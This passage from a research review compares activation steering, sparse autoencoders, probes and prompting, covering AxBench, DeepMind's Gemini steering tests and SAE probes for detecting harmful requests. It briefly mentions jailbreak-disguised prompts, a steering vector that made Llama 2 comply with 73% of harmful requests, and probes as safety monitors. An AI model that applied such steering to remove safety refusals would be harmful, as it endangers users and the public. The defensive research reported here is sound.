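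GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then wrote texts with and without each concept. Some of the texts without it were made deliberately hard by using one of the concept's words in another sense. Generating the data cost about $0.008 per concept. Difference-in-means, linear probes and finetuning all learn from these labelled examples, but the basic sparse autoencoder method doesn't use them and instead takes the feature labelled with that concept.

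AxBench has two tasks. In detection, a method scores each text for how strongly a concept is present. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

In steering, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it to bring in the concept. Each concept gets ten instructions, five for choosing the steering strength and five for measuring the result. GPT-4o-mini grades every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether the concept appears, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

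score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

and it is zero if any of the three grades is zero. An unsteered model that answers well but never mentions the concept gets grades of 0, 2 and 2. The ordinary average would be a respectable 1.33, while the harmonic mean is 0.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) includes steered answers that illustrate the scale. With a feature for alcohol turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. With a feature for China turned up, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer scored 2, 0 and 1, and so 0 overall.

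For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt for each concept instructing Gemma to include the concept in its answers. This baseline is easy to reproduce. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated it on Gemma 2 9B with prompts averaging 93 tokens and scored 1.079, compared with 1.075 in the original.

Wu and colleagues also entered their own method, ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), which trains one direction per concept for both detection and steering. Multiplying an activation by the direction gives the detection score, and adding the direction to the activation steers the model. Training adjusts the direction so that adding it makes the model more likely to write the example texts that contain the concept. A ReFT-r1 vector is therefore a trained steering vector, whereas CAA computes its vector by averaging.

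### Prompting won at steering, difference-in-means at detection

The first two columns of figures are averages over all four places, and the last two cover only the larger model. LoReFT is a finetuning method that trains a small change to the activations instead of the weights.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering, average | Steering, 9B layer 20 | Steering, 9B layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
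| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

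Difference-in-means came first at detection, but its lead over the linear probe and ReFT-r1 is too small to matter. Almost every method that used labelled examples did well. Even a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so the task doesn't require much understanding of a model's internals.

The sparse autoencoders' score of 0.695 is poor by comparison, and most of the shortfall seems to come from the features' labels. When the team used the labelled examples to pick whichever feature best separated the texts, the score rose to 0.917, which only matched counting words. The dictionary usually contained a feature that tracked the concept, but the feature labelled with that concept was often a different one.

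Both methods did worse on steering. Difference-in-means averaged 0.239, about 27% of prompting's score. On the larger model, it reached 30% of prompting's score at layer 20 and 15% at layer 31. The claim in the paper's subtitle that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders is accurate, but a reader could easily take it as a victory for simple steering vectors. Their score was 0.07 higher than that of the sparse autoencoders and 0.66 lower than that of prompting.

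Methods that were good at detecting a concept were also not always good at producing it. The linear probe was second best at detection but the worst in the table at steering. Choosing an SAE feature with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen raise the possible objection that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. They accept that the comparison still matters for most practical uses. Someone who wants a model to talk about baseball, for example, needs a method that works, whatever the reason.

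*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, found 24 papers that compared prompting with methods that change a model's internal representations. The internal methods steered better in 75% of the cases, and the survey singles out AxBench as a thorough comparison that found the opposite. The type of concept may explain part of the difference, since most AxBench concepts are concrete subjects, which are easy to request in words. The quality of the prompts probably matters too. AxBench had a separate prompt written for every concept, while researchers presenting a new steering method have little incentive to improve the prompt they compare it with.

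Training helps steering vectors considerably, as ReFT-r1's scores suggest. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trained them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and significantly narrowed the gap with prompting. It also tested suppressing a concept, and its vectors withstood adversarial user prompts that defeated defensive instructions. For safety, that resistance may be more useful than a high score for making a model mention a given concept.

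### Features that read and features that write

In May 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov published the first detailed defence of sparse autoencoders, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They argued that AxBench had steered with the wrong features, because a feature that responds to a word does not necessarily make the model write about it.

Their test for this takes one run of the model and no examples of the concept. They multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next word, which gives a list of 20 tokens the feature ought to promote. They then run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature turned up strongly, and measure how much more probable the top token on the list becomes. The result is the feature's output score.

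Two features of Gemma 2 2B illustrate the difference. The first, in layer 8, responds to the word "primary" and has an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no visible effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". The second, in layer 22, promotes the word "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a normal sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Features in the early layers tended to track the input, those in the late layers tended to affect the output, and few did both.

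On AxBench's concepts for the 9B model, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score to 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes sparse autoencoders competitive with supervised methods.

Filtering accounts for about 70% of the total gain at layer 20 and only 25% at layer 31. The rest comes from a higher starting point. Without filtering, the paper's own run of the sparse autoencoders scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. The paper suggests that different instructions or an unstable judge might explain the difference. It also says that filtered features reach 90.7% of the best supervised method's performance at layer 20, but that figure compares them with LoRA, which scored 0.602. ReFT-r1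 scored 0.630 at that layer, so the correct figure is 87%.

The averages are also not directly comparable. The 0.546 average covers only the concepts whose features passed the filtering test, while the scores for prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all 500. A user whose concept was filtered out has no feature to steer with, and even the features that passed scored only about half as high as prompting.

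The central observation has held up well, though. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that, across several tasks and steering methods, picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour was never the best policy. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict steerability from the dictionary alone, without running the model. The closeness of a feature's direction to its neighbours partly predicted how much strength it needed, with rank correlations of up to 0.546 in size. On Qwen3-8B, this closeness indicated whether a feature would steer at all, but not which usable features would need more strength.

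### Arithmetic, capital letters and the word "Since"

AxBench mostly measures whether a model mentions a topic. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, ETH Zurich, October 2025) compared single SAE features with difference-in-means vectors on mathematical reasoning and on following formatting instructions.

Xie looked for a reasoning feature by running Gemma 2 on problems with and without worked examples in the prompt. He wanted features that were highly active just before the answer, but only when the examples were present. Holding such a feature at constant strength made the model write "Since Since Since", so he applied it strongly at the first token and let it fade over the next eight or nine.

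The feature beat the difference-in-means vector in seven of eight comparisons, across four sets of arithmetic word problems and two model sizes. On GSM8K, a standard set of school problems, the 2B model solved 5.8% unaided, 13.0% with the vector and 18.9% with the feature. The exception was GSM8K on the 9B model, where the vector reached 58.7% and the feature 52.2%. An answer counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, and each figure comes from a single run.

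Xie also tested a baseline that many steering papers omit, which was to start the answer with the word that the feature tended to produce. On the 2B model that word was "Since", and starting with it solved 18.4% of the GSM8K problems, about the same as the feature. On the 9B model the word was "to", and its scores were within 2.5 percentage points of the feature's on all four sets. So the feature did beat the steering vector on reasoning, but starting the answer with a single word worked about as well as the feature. A prompt with eight worked examples did much better than either, solving 27.3% of GSM8K on the smaller model and 69.7% on the larger.

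The formatting results were mixed. Difference-in-means got the model to write valid JSON, a structured data format, 97.6% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the best feature. For answers in capital letters, the best feature worked 81.6% of the time, compared with 65.5% for difference-in-means and 70.1% for asking the model to use capitals. Neuronpedia's label for that feature is about rules and conditions in user agreements. Such texts presumably contain a lot of capitals, but searching the labels for "uppercase" would not have turned up the feature.

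### The Eiffel Tower in Llama

AxBench's low scores were hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Golden Gate Claude demonstration. A public attempt to reproduce the demonstration on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, used a feature for the Eiffel Tower from the model's middle layer. It kept AxBench's three grades but had a different model as judge.

Steering worked only within a narrow range of strengths. The best strength was about half the typical size of an activation at that layer. Much weaker steering had no effect, and much stronger steering produced strings of the letter E. The best strength also depended on the question. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but showed no clear effect when asked for business ideas. At 11, it mentioned the tower in its business ideas but wrote gibberish about itself.

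On 400 instructions, the steered model scored 0.44. The unsteered model scored 1.67 with a system prompt to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer. Fixing the feature at a constant value, as Anthropic had done, made the model mention the tower more often than adding a constant amount did, although Wu and colleagues had found the reverse on Gemma. Discouraging repetition improved fluency. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once, with strengths chosen by an elaborate search, was barely better than steering one.

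This is one concept on one model, so it can't overturn an average over 500 concepts, but it does suggest that Golden Gate Claude and AxBench are compatible. The demonstration used a hand-picked feature, and its audience was delighted by the strange answers, whereas AxBench deducts points for strangeness.

### Better labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, published the most ambitious rebuttal in May 2026. They suspected that the feature labels were at fault, so they replaced them with tags that people had given to their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely active in other posts.

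They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches from each of 11 sites, covering subjects from cooking to law. They then chose each feature's steering strength from 20 settings. They developed the method on layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B and left layer 17 untouched until the end, to avoid tuning the method to its own test.

On several of the sites, the features scored roughly 0.6, about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. A random sample of features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported, so more lenient judging doesn't explain the improvement. Removing the output score from the procedure made little difference. This is mildly surprising given Arad and colleagues' results, and suggests that a feature with an accurate label will usually steer the model.

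But the comparison with LoRA favors the features. The features were the 50 best matches per site, while LoRA's score is an average over 500 concepts not selected for ease. The new labels were also simpler. When Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting with these labels, its score rose too and stayed above the features' score. They didn't rerun LoRA, which might well have gained as much. They also couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with another group's public dictionaries.

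Their inspection of the judge, GPT-4o-mini, helps in interpreting every AxBench score. With a feature for ornithology turned up, Gemma wrote a biography of Walt Disney that said he began life as a rather plain bird and grew up among finches. The judge gave it 0 for the concept. It also gave 0 when a feature for Spain made the model comment its code in Spanish. In a small trial, students tended to grade some answers more generously than the judge did, but the trial gave no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

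### What happens to the label-free advantage

The original reason for training a large dictionary was that nobody has to name the concepts first. Supervised selection loses much of that advantage because it needs labeled examples of each concept. Someone with hundreds of posts tagged "baseball" can make a difference-in-means vector from them within minutes, or use them to train a ReFT-r1 vector. Based on AxBench's figures, the ReFT-r1 vector would probably steer better than a carefully chosen feature at layer 20 and somewhat worse at layer 31.

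Labelled examples are also no longer expensive. At $0.008 per concept, data for 16,384 concepts, the size of Gemma Scope's smallest dictionaries, would cost about $130. Wu and colleagues trained and released collections of supervised directions on this scale, so a researcher can now have a large catalogue of steerable concepts without training a sparse autoencoder.

She would still need a list of concepts, and AxBench took its list from a sparse autoencoder's labels. This part of the original case still holds. Both of AxBench's tasks begin with a named concept, which suits steering vectors and probes. Neither tests whether a dictionary can reveal something about a model that nobody had thought to look for, so a low score on AxBench is little evidence that it can't.

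The rebuttals also differ in whether they need labelled data. Arad and colleagues' output score needs no examples of the concept, so it keeps that advantage of sparse autoencoders, but it only identifies which features will steer and relies on existing labels for what they mean. Jørgensen and Hansen use labelled data, but only to name features that already exist. They argue that steering with these features has a scientific use, because if turning up the "baseball" feature makes a model write about baseball, the label is probably right and not an accident of the dataset. They recommend feature steering less as a way to control a product, and describe it as "controlled damage" to the model.

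### Twenty months to a common test

AxBench appeared about 20 months after the forum post on steering GPT-2-XL, 15 months after *Towards Monosemanticity* and 6 months after Gemma Scope. Wu and colleagues presented it at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in July 2025.

Gemma Scope and the labels for its features came out only in the second half of 2024, so the sparse autoencoder half of the test could hardly have been run much sooner than it was. The expensive route and the cheap one depended on each other in this case, since a company paid for the dictionaries and a university tested how well they worked.

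Small teams could have run the steering half of the test in 2023, when open chat models, contrast pairs and language models that could act as judges were all available. Comparing difference-in-means with well-written prompts on a few hundred concepts would have cost very little, but the steering papers of that period compared their methods with prompting on only a handful of behaviours. No team ran a large common test, perhaps because a new method makes a better paper than a comparison of old ones.

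AxBench gave researchers a common score to debate. Arad and colleagues replied within four months, using the same concepts and the same three grades. By 2026 the benchmark had become a routine check for new methods. For example, *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) presents a method for steering a model's answers towards different levels of a scheme for classifying educational tasks. It reports AxBench scores as its standardised evaluation, with CAA as one of the baselines.

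## Google DeepMind tests both methods against simple baselines

Around the time of AxBench, two groups at Google DeepMind ran their own tests. One, which included Alex Turner, tried to make Google's Gemini models more truthful with a steering vector. The other, the interpretability team behind Gemma Scope, tried to detect harmful requests with sparse autoencoders. Both groups wanted their method to succeed but stopped when ordinary techniques did as well or better.

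### A vector trained on its effects

CAA had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that it didn't carry over to Gemini 1.5, so Turner's group tried a trained vector. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had introduced the method in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* as BiPO (bi-directional preference optimization). Turner's group called it BiDPO.

Cao and colleagues thought that CAA reads the model's activations in the wrong place. CAA relies on the activation at the letter A to represent the behaviour described in answer A. In one example, a user has found buried gold and asks Llama 2 whether to keep it secret. They forced the model to choose A, which was to keep the gold, added the CAA vector for seeking wealth, and let the model continue. It wrote that it couldn't recommend keeping the gold secret, so the activation at the letter was evidently a poor guide to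 what the model would write next.

BiDPO instead trains the vector on its effect. Each training example has a question q, a response r⁺ that shows the behaviour and a response r⁻ that shows the opposite. The vector v starts at zero, and training adjusts it to reduce

loss = −log σ( d·β·[ log( P(r⁺ | q, d·v) / P(r⁺ | q) ) − log( P(r⁻ | q, d·v) / P(r⁻ | q) ) ] )

P(r | q, d·v) is the probability that the model assigns to a response when d·v is added to its activations at one layer, and P(r | q) is the probability without steering. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, β is a constant, and d is randomly set to 1 or −1. The formula comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for finetuning chat models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. BiDPO trains only the vector, not the model's weights.

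A zero vector changes nothing, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, if adding v doubles the probability of r⁺ and halves that of r⁻, the bracket equals log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. When d is −1, training subtracts the vector, and the loss reaches 0.22 only if subtraction halves the probability of r⁺ and doubles that of r⁻. Training therefore favours a vector that works in both directions, which CAA's sycophancy and hallucination vectors often failed to do.

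On Llama 2 7B Chat, adding a BiDPO vector made the model comply with 73% of harmful requests, compared with 0% for vectors from CAA and a similar averaging method. Subtracting the BiDPO vector reduced the success rate of an adversarial attack from 16% to 0%. But Cao and colleagues compared their vectors only with other steering vectors, so these results don't show whether a prompt or finetuning would have worked better.

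### Gains on one Gemini and none on the next

Turner's group hoped steering would improve Gemini more than prompting and finetuning could, with fewer examples. It also hoped developers could use vectors for quick fixes, such as blocking a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). The group trained vectors on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, and used the same questions for the rival methods.

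The table shows the gains in percentage points over the unmodified model, which scored about 75% in both versions of Gemini 1.5.

| | Gemini 1.5v1 | Gemini 1.5v2 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 examples in the prompt | 4 | 20 |
| BiDPO vector | 16 | 17.6 |
| LoRA | 17.8 | at least 20 |
| LoRA and BiDPO vector | 19 | no better than LoRA alone |

On the first version, the vector gained four times as much as the prompt and nearly as much as LoRA, although LoRA changed every layer of the model and the vector changed only one. A vector trained for one step on one question raised the TruthfulQA score by more than 10 points. Some vectors gained about 11 points with little effect on tests of general ability. An internal client at Google strongly preferred the steered model to one with a system prompt.

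A few early results gave reason for caution. Combining the vector with LoRA gave an advantage smaller than its standard error. When the model reasoned in writing before it answered, steering improved its TruthfulQA score only slightly and lowered its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. The group concluded that a product would have to apply the vector selectively.

Nearly all the good signs disappeared with the second version of Gemini 1.5. Putting the 256 examples in the prompt now gave 95%, while BiDPO gave 92.6%. The vector's gain was slightly larger than before, but the new model was much better at learning from examples in its prompt. The group realised in hindsight that the old model had been unusually bad at this.

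With 256 test questions, a gap of 2.4 points is only about one standard error, so the second result is closer to a tie than a defeat for steering. A tie was still enough to end the project, because prompting and LoRA were already available and well understood. Steering had also lost its other advantages. Steering with one training question no longer gave a reliable gain, while LoRA gained 13 points from 16 questions. In a blind comparison of free-form answers, the steered model did slightly worse than the unsteered one. The internal client, given a new vector for the new model, now strongly preferred the system prompt.

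One of the early successes was the result of an error. On part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up answers, the vector had seemed to raise accuracy from 25% to 56%. The group later found that the correct answer to every question had been reversed. If each question had two options, the vector had actually lowered accuracy from 75% to 44%, and the starting score of 25% should have raised suspicion because it was well below the 50% expected from guessing.

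Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja published the result with a list of their mistakes. They should have read a representative sample of every dataset, including its answer key. When they did, they concluded that the multiple-choice versions of both TruthfulQA and HaluEval were of low quality, so the vector may have captured superficial patterns in the questions and little about truth. They should also have tested long answers sooner. Their validation sets were so small that only gains of about 10 points could be distinguished from noise, which made it hard to build on small improvements. Undetected software bugs wasted several days of engineering and compromised some results.

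They also found that ordinary DPO worked about as well as the bi-directional version (BiDPO), and recommended the simpler method. This leaves little reason to treat BiDPO as a special technique, but it doesn't undermine the case for training vectors.

Turner acknowledged that Ryan Greenblatt, who had been sceptical, predicted the outcome better than he did. In a comment, Turner recalled noticing his own resistance to the first negative results and realising that losing a bet hurt most. He still thought steering had targeted uses, especially if a system applies the vector only when it detects a particular problem, but he no longer expected it to improve models in general.

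### Detecting harmful requests

The interpretability team had put a great deal of work into sparse autoencoders but had no direct way to check whether the autoencoders had found a model's true features. So it looked for a practical task that other people cared about and on which sparse autoencoders could compete with good baselines. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on the first task, detecting prompts in which a user wants help to cause harm.

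Linear probes can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones when the test prompts resemble the training prompts. The team expected them to do worse when the test prompts were different. An ordinary probe, which the team called dense, uses every dimension of the activation and can pick up any accidental difference between harmful and harmless examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE features is less able to do so. If those features represented concepts such as danger or violence, the probe should keep working when the wording changed.

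Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They disguised some of the harmful requests with four jailbreaks, including an instruction to play a role and a string of optimised nonsense characters. They also turned harmful requests into harmless prompts, for example by asking only how many words a request contained. For the out-of-distribution test, they used other datasets, two jailbreaks absent from the probes' training data, and new ways of making requests harmless, such as asking the model to repeat a request in capital letters. They labelled a prompt harmful if the user's aim was harmful, whether or not the jailbreak worked.

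The team trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, using layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. The dense probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 out-of-distribution. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate even the training prompts properly. Probes with several features did much better, and those with about 20 fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts. But they did noticeably worse on the new jailbreaks and datasets, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

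The dictionaries in this first test came from Gemma Scope. The team suspected that they lacked features specific to conversations, so it finetuned them on real chat exchanges, which closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new dictionaries entirely on chat data worked no better than finetuning the old ones.

Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstructions left out information that probes needed to generalize. The team trained a dense probe on the reconstructions instead of the original activations. On prompts similar to the training data, this lowered AUROC by less than 0.003. On out-of-distribution prompts, it lowered AUROC by 0.048 with the original SAE and 0.039 with the finetuned one.

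The baseline's AUROC of 0.999 left almost no room for improvement, so sparse autoencoders could at best match it. The team had said that coming close would be encouraging, and in some cases the best single feature from the finetuned dictionaries did. But the result says little about how sparse autoencoders would perform on tasks where dense probes struggle.

Sparse autoencoders also helped the team improve the data used to train the dense probe. One feature separated an early version of the data very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the dense probe would presumably have learned them and done worse on new prompts.

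### Why the team changed direction

Smith and colleagues found the probing results disheartening, but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. They also pointed to AxBench, to a failed attempt by others to use SAE features to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model, and to known faults such as feature absorption. Few successful applications had a clear comparison to baselines, and most of those involved simple concepts or contrived settings. Any one failure might only reflect a bad choice of task, but the team argued that if sparse autoencoders were a great advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines.

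The team therefore made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. It turned to comparing models before and after finetuning, and to studying models trained to deceive and models that reason in writing before they answer. It was also struck by how well linear probes worked, and thought that developers could already use them as monitors that need little computation to detect unsafe behaviour in their best models.

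Smith and colleagues still recommended sparse autoencoders for exploring strange behaviour in a model and for finding faults in datasets. They thought further research was worthwhile if it addressed the method's limitations or greatly reduced the compute that dictionaries need, but saw less value in further small improvements to reconstruction. The team released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

Some readers thought the team had chosen the wrong test. One argued that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have already defined and labelled. A dictionary might contain the model's own, slightly different version of harmful intent, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent. A probe using that feature would score lower on the benchmark, even though the feature might predict the model's behaviour better. The commenter suggested testing whether features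 could predict behaviour, such as whether the model would refuse a request.

This is a good objection to treating the result as proof that the features are unreal, but it is less help to someone who needs to detect harmful requests. Neel Nanda, the post's last author, had hoped for more than discovering features, and said he changed his mind because of this failed application and several others.

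Sam Marks, the first author of earlier work on circuits of SAE features, also criticised the choice of applications. He thought that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value lay in finding problems nobody had anticipated, and that more of it came from cases where people know what to look for but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, it may be hard to find data that distinguishes a model saying what it believes from one saying what people want to hear. Training a probe requires such data, but a person can inspect SAE features and remove the unwanted ones without it.

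Marks's own example was a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. He and his colleagues had removed the gender features without using any examples labelled by gender. But he acknowledged that deleting certain words also worked well on this task, which made it weaker evidence for the method. The argument remains plausible, but a convincing case would need a problem that deleting words doesn't solve.

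### Many datasets and stronger baselines

A single task can't support a general conclusion, but a larger study had already appeared in February 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on 113 datasets, with tasks such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. Its two lead authors were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda were co-authors, so the study was not a fully independent check on DeepMind's work.

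The researchers tested whether someone who already has good probing methods gains anything by adding SAE probes, and called this the "quiver of arrows" test. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations, chose the best on validation data, and measured its performance on test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the options. This prevents the common mistake of trying many dictionaries and reporting whichever did best on the test data.

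With plenty of data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class rare, or assigning wrong labels to up to half the examples. None of these conditions gave SAE probes a meaningful average advantage.

SAE probes also did worse than the baseline when the test data differed in kind from the training data, and one case shows why. A feature for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, this fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. The feature mainly detected English words, although its description had suggested that it detected a concept.

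In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), Kantamneni and Engels described being repeatedly misled by promising results that vanished when they tried harder to find a good baseline. They wrote that they had really wanted sparse autoencoders to win. Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and Engels did the same, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the prompt's last token. When they let the baseline combine information from the whole prompt, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

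A simple baseline also found the same dataset errors as an SAE. An SAE feature for ungrammatical text was active on many sentences labelled grammatical in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, and these sentences often were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models classed 25% of a sample as mislabelled. Logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a linear probe, exposed the same problem. It could also reveal a flaw in another dataset, where text written by AI usually ended in a full stop and human text often ended in a space.

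These two cases favor sparse autoencoders more than the probing scores do. On the mislabelled sentences, the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. The researchers also noticed the faults through SAE features before they found a way to detect them without SAEs. They said that SAEs made this much easier when the dictionaries and descriptions already existed, and they expected the simpler method to miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third strongest in the data.

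A reader objected that the study had probed every dataset at the layer where the baselines did best, although some concepts might have cleaner SAE features at other layers. Someone replied that this favoured the baselines somewhat but probably didn't make much difference. The researchers also tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs were better at reconstruction, but any improvement in probing was too small to be statistically clear.

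### Known and unknown concepts

In *Position*, a paper from Cornell University and the University of California, Berkeley, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explained why the method could still be of interest despite the failures. They divided tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. In probing and steering, it is an input, because the researcher names it first. It is an output when the researcher is trying to find out, for example, what makes people click on news headlines or what a model represents while it does addition. They argued that the negative results all come from tasks where the concept is an input, and the most promising results from tasks where it is an output.

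Dictionaries should do poorly at the first kind of task because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation. A probe on SAE features therefore starts at a disadvantage.

The distinction fits what DeepMind's team found useful in practice, but that doesn't show that sparse autoencoders are the best tool for discovery. When discussing the results, a member of the team compared sparse autoencoders to other unsupervised methods, such as clustering, which give a useful first impression but often divide the data in awkward ways. He thought it was unclear whether sparse autoencoders produced better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to a model's activations nor expensive training. Peng and colleagues also acknowledged some recent successes with known concepts, so the distinction isn't absolute.

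### Comparing dictionaries with random directions

Discovery depends on the features being real. In February 2026, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, a team based mainly in Moscow, questioned the usual evidence that they are. They first returned to Conjecture's 2022 test on artificial activations, whose true directions are known. Conjecture had recovered almost all of them when there were twice as many directions as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many (3,200 directions in 100 dimensions), which is closer to the ratio in modern dictionaries.

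They also made some features far more common than others, as in real text. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, which would normally look respectable. But three of them, including JumpReLU and the Matryoshka design, recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, OpenAI's design, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, OpenAI's design recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

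The experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good features. The exact percentages are weaker evidence about real models, because the artificial features interfered with one another more than they would under the method's usual assumptions. About 20 were active at once in 100 dimensions, or one for every five dimensions. At that density, Gemma 2 2B would have about 460 active features per token, while the team's dictionaries for that model used 80–320. But this crowding alone did not make recovery impossible, since the OpenAI design scored almost perfectly on equally common features.

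The team trained dictionaries on real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with partly random versions. One version froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder in the same way. A third, called soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity to its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

The soft-frozen version performed nearly as well as the fully trained dictionary. With one design, it scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training, and it did at least as well at editing particular facts in the model's output. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that good scores on the standard measures don't prove that a dictionary has learned meaningful features.

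But the "soft-frozen" version could still learn a lot, because its restriction is looser than the name suggests. A cosine similarity of at least 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept's direction, and that turn can raise the cosine similarity between them from about zero to 0.6.

The fully frozen versions are a better test of what random directions can do, and they did worse on most measures. They explained 58–60% of the variance, while a fully trained dictionary explained 85%. They scored about 0.57–0.63 at editing facts, compared with 0.72–0.74. Only about 30% of the features with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

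Probing was the exception. When each concept was probed with its single best feature, the dictionary with random decoder directions was 70% accurate, the same as the fully trained one, and the one with a random encoder was 65% accurate. Among 73,728 features, some will match almost any concept by chance. This weakens one of AxBench's more encouraging findings for sparse autoencoders, that researchers could usually use labelled examples to find a feature that tracked the concept. Such a feature may exist even if the dictionary hasn't learned the concept.

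A commenter had also objected that the test in the earlier comparison of trained and random transformers was easier than it looked. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, the commenter accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automated scoring. The sampled features from the random models all responded to single tokens, which are easy to describe and predict.

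Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not judging the method itself. They propose that anyone with a new design should show that it clearly beats the frozen versions. This test takes little compute, since each training run took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and researchers could have adopted it in 2023.

### Starting, stopping and the wait for a strong baseline

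The steering project was easy to start because training a BiDPO vector takes only a few hundred questions and a short run. Most of the effort was people's time, spent building the software, tuning the settings and investigating misleading results. Stopping was also easy, since nobody else used the vectors and Turner's group could switch to prompting or LoRA, which it had been running all along.

The SAE probing study was cheap only because the dictionaries already existed. Training them for Gemma Scope had probably taken around $500,000 worth of computing, besides the work of its ten authors, while testing them took a few thousand prompts and some finetuning. Stopping the work affected a whole research programme and the many outsiders who had built on it. But the earlier spending wasn't entirely wasted, since the dictionaries remained useful for exploring models and data.

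Despite the difference in the resources they require, both methods went about equally long without a demanding comparison. For activation steering, about 16 months passed between the 2023 forum post and September 2024, when Google publicly released the updated Gemini 1.5 models. About as much time passed between the first sparse autoencoder results on real language models, in September 2023, and the comparisons of early 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier papers reporting that SAEs had failed to help with a practical task.

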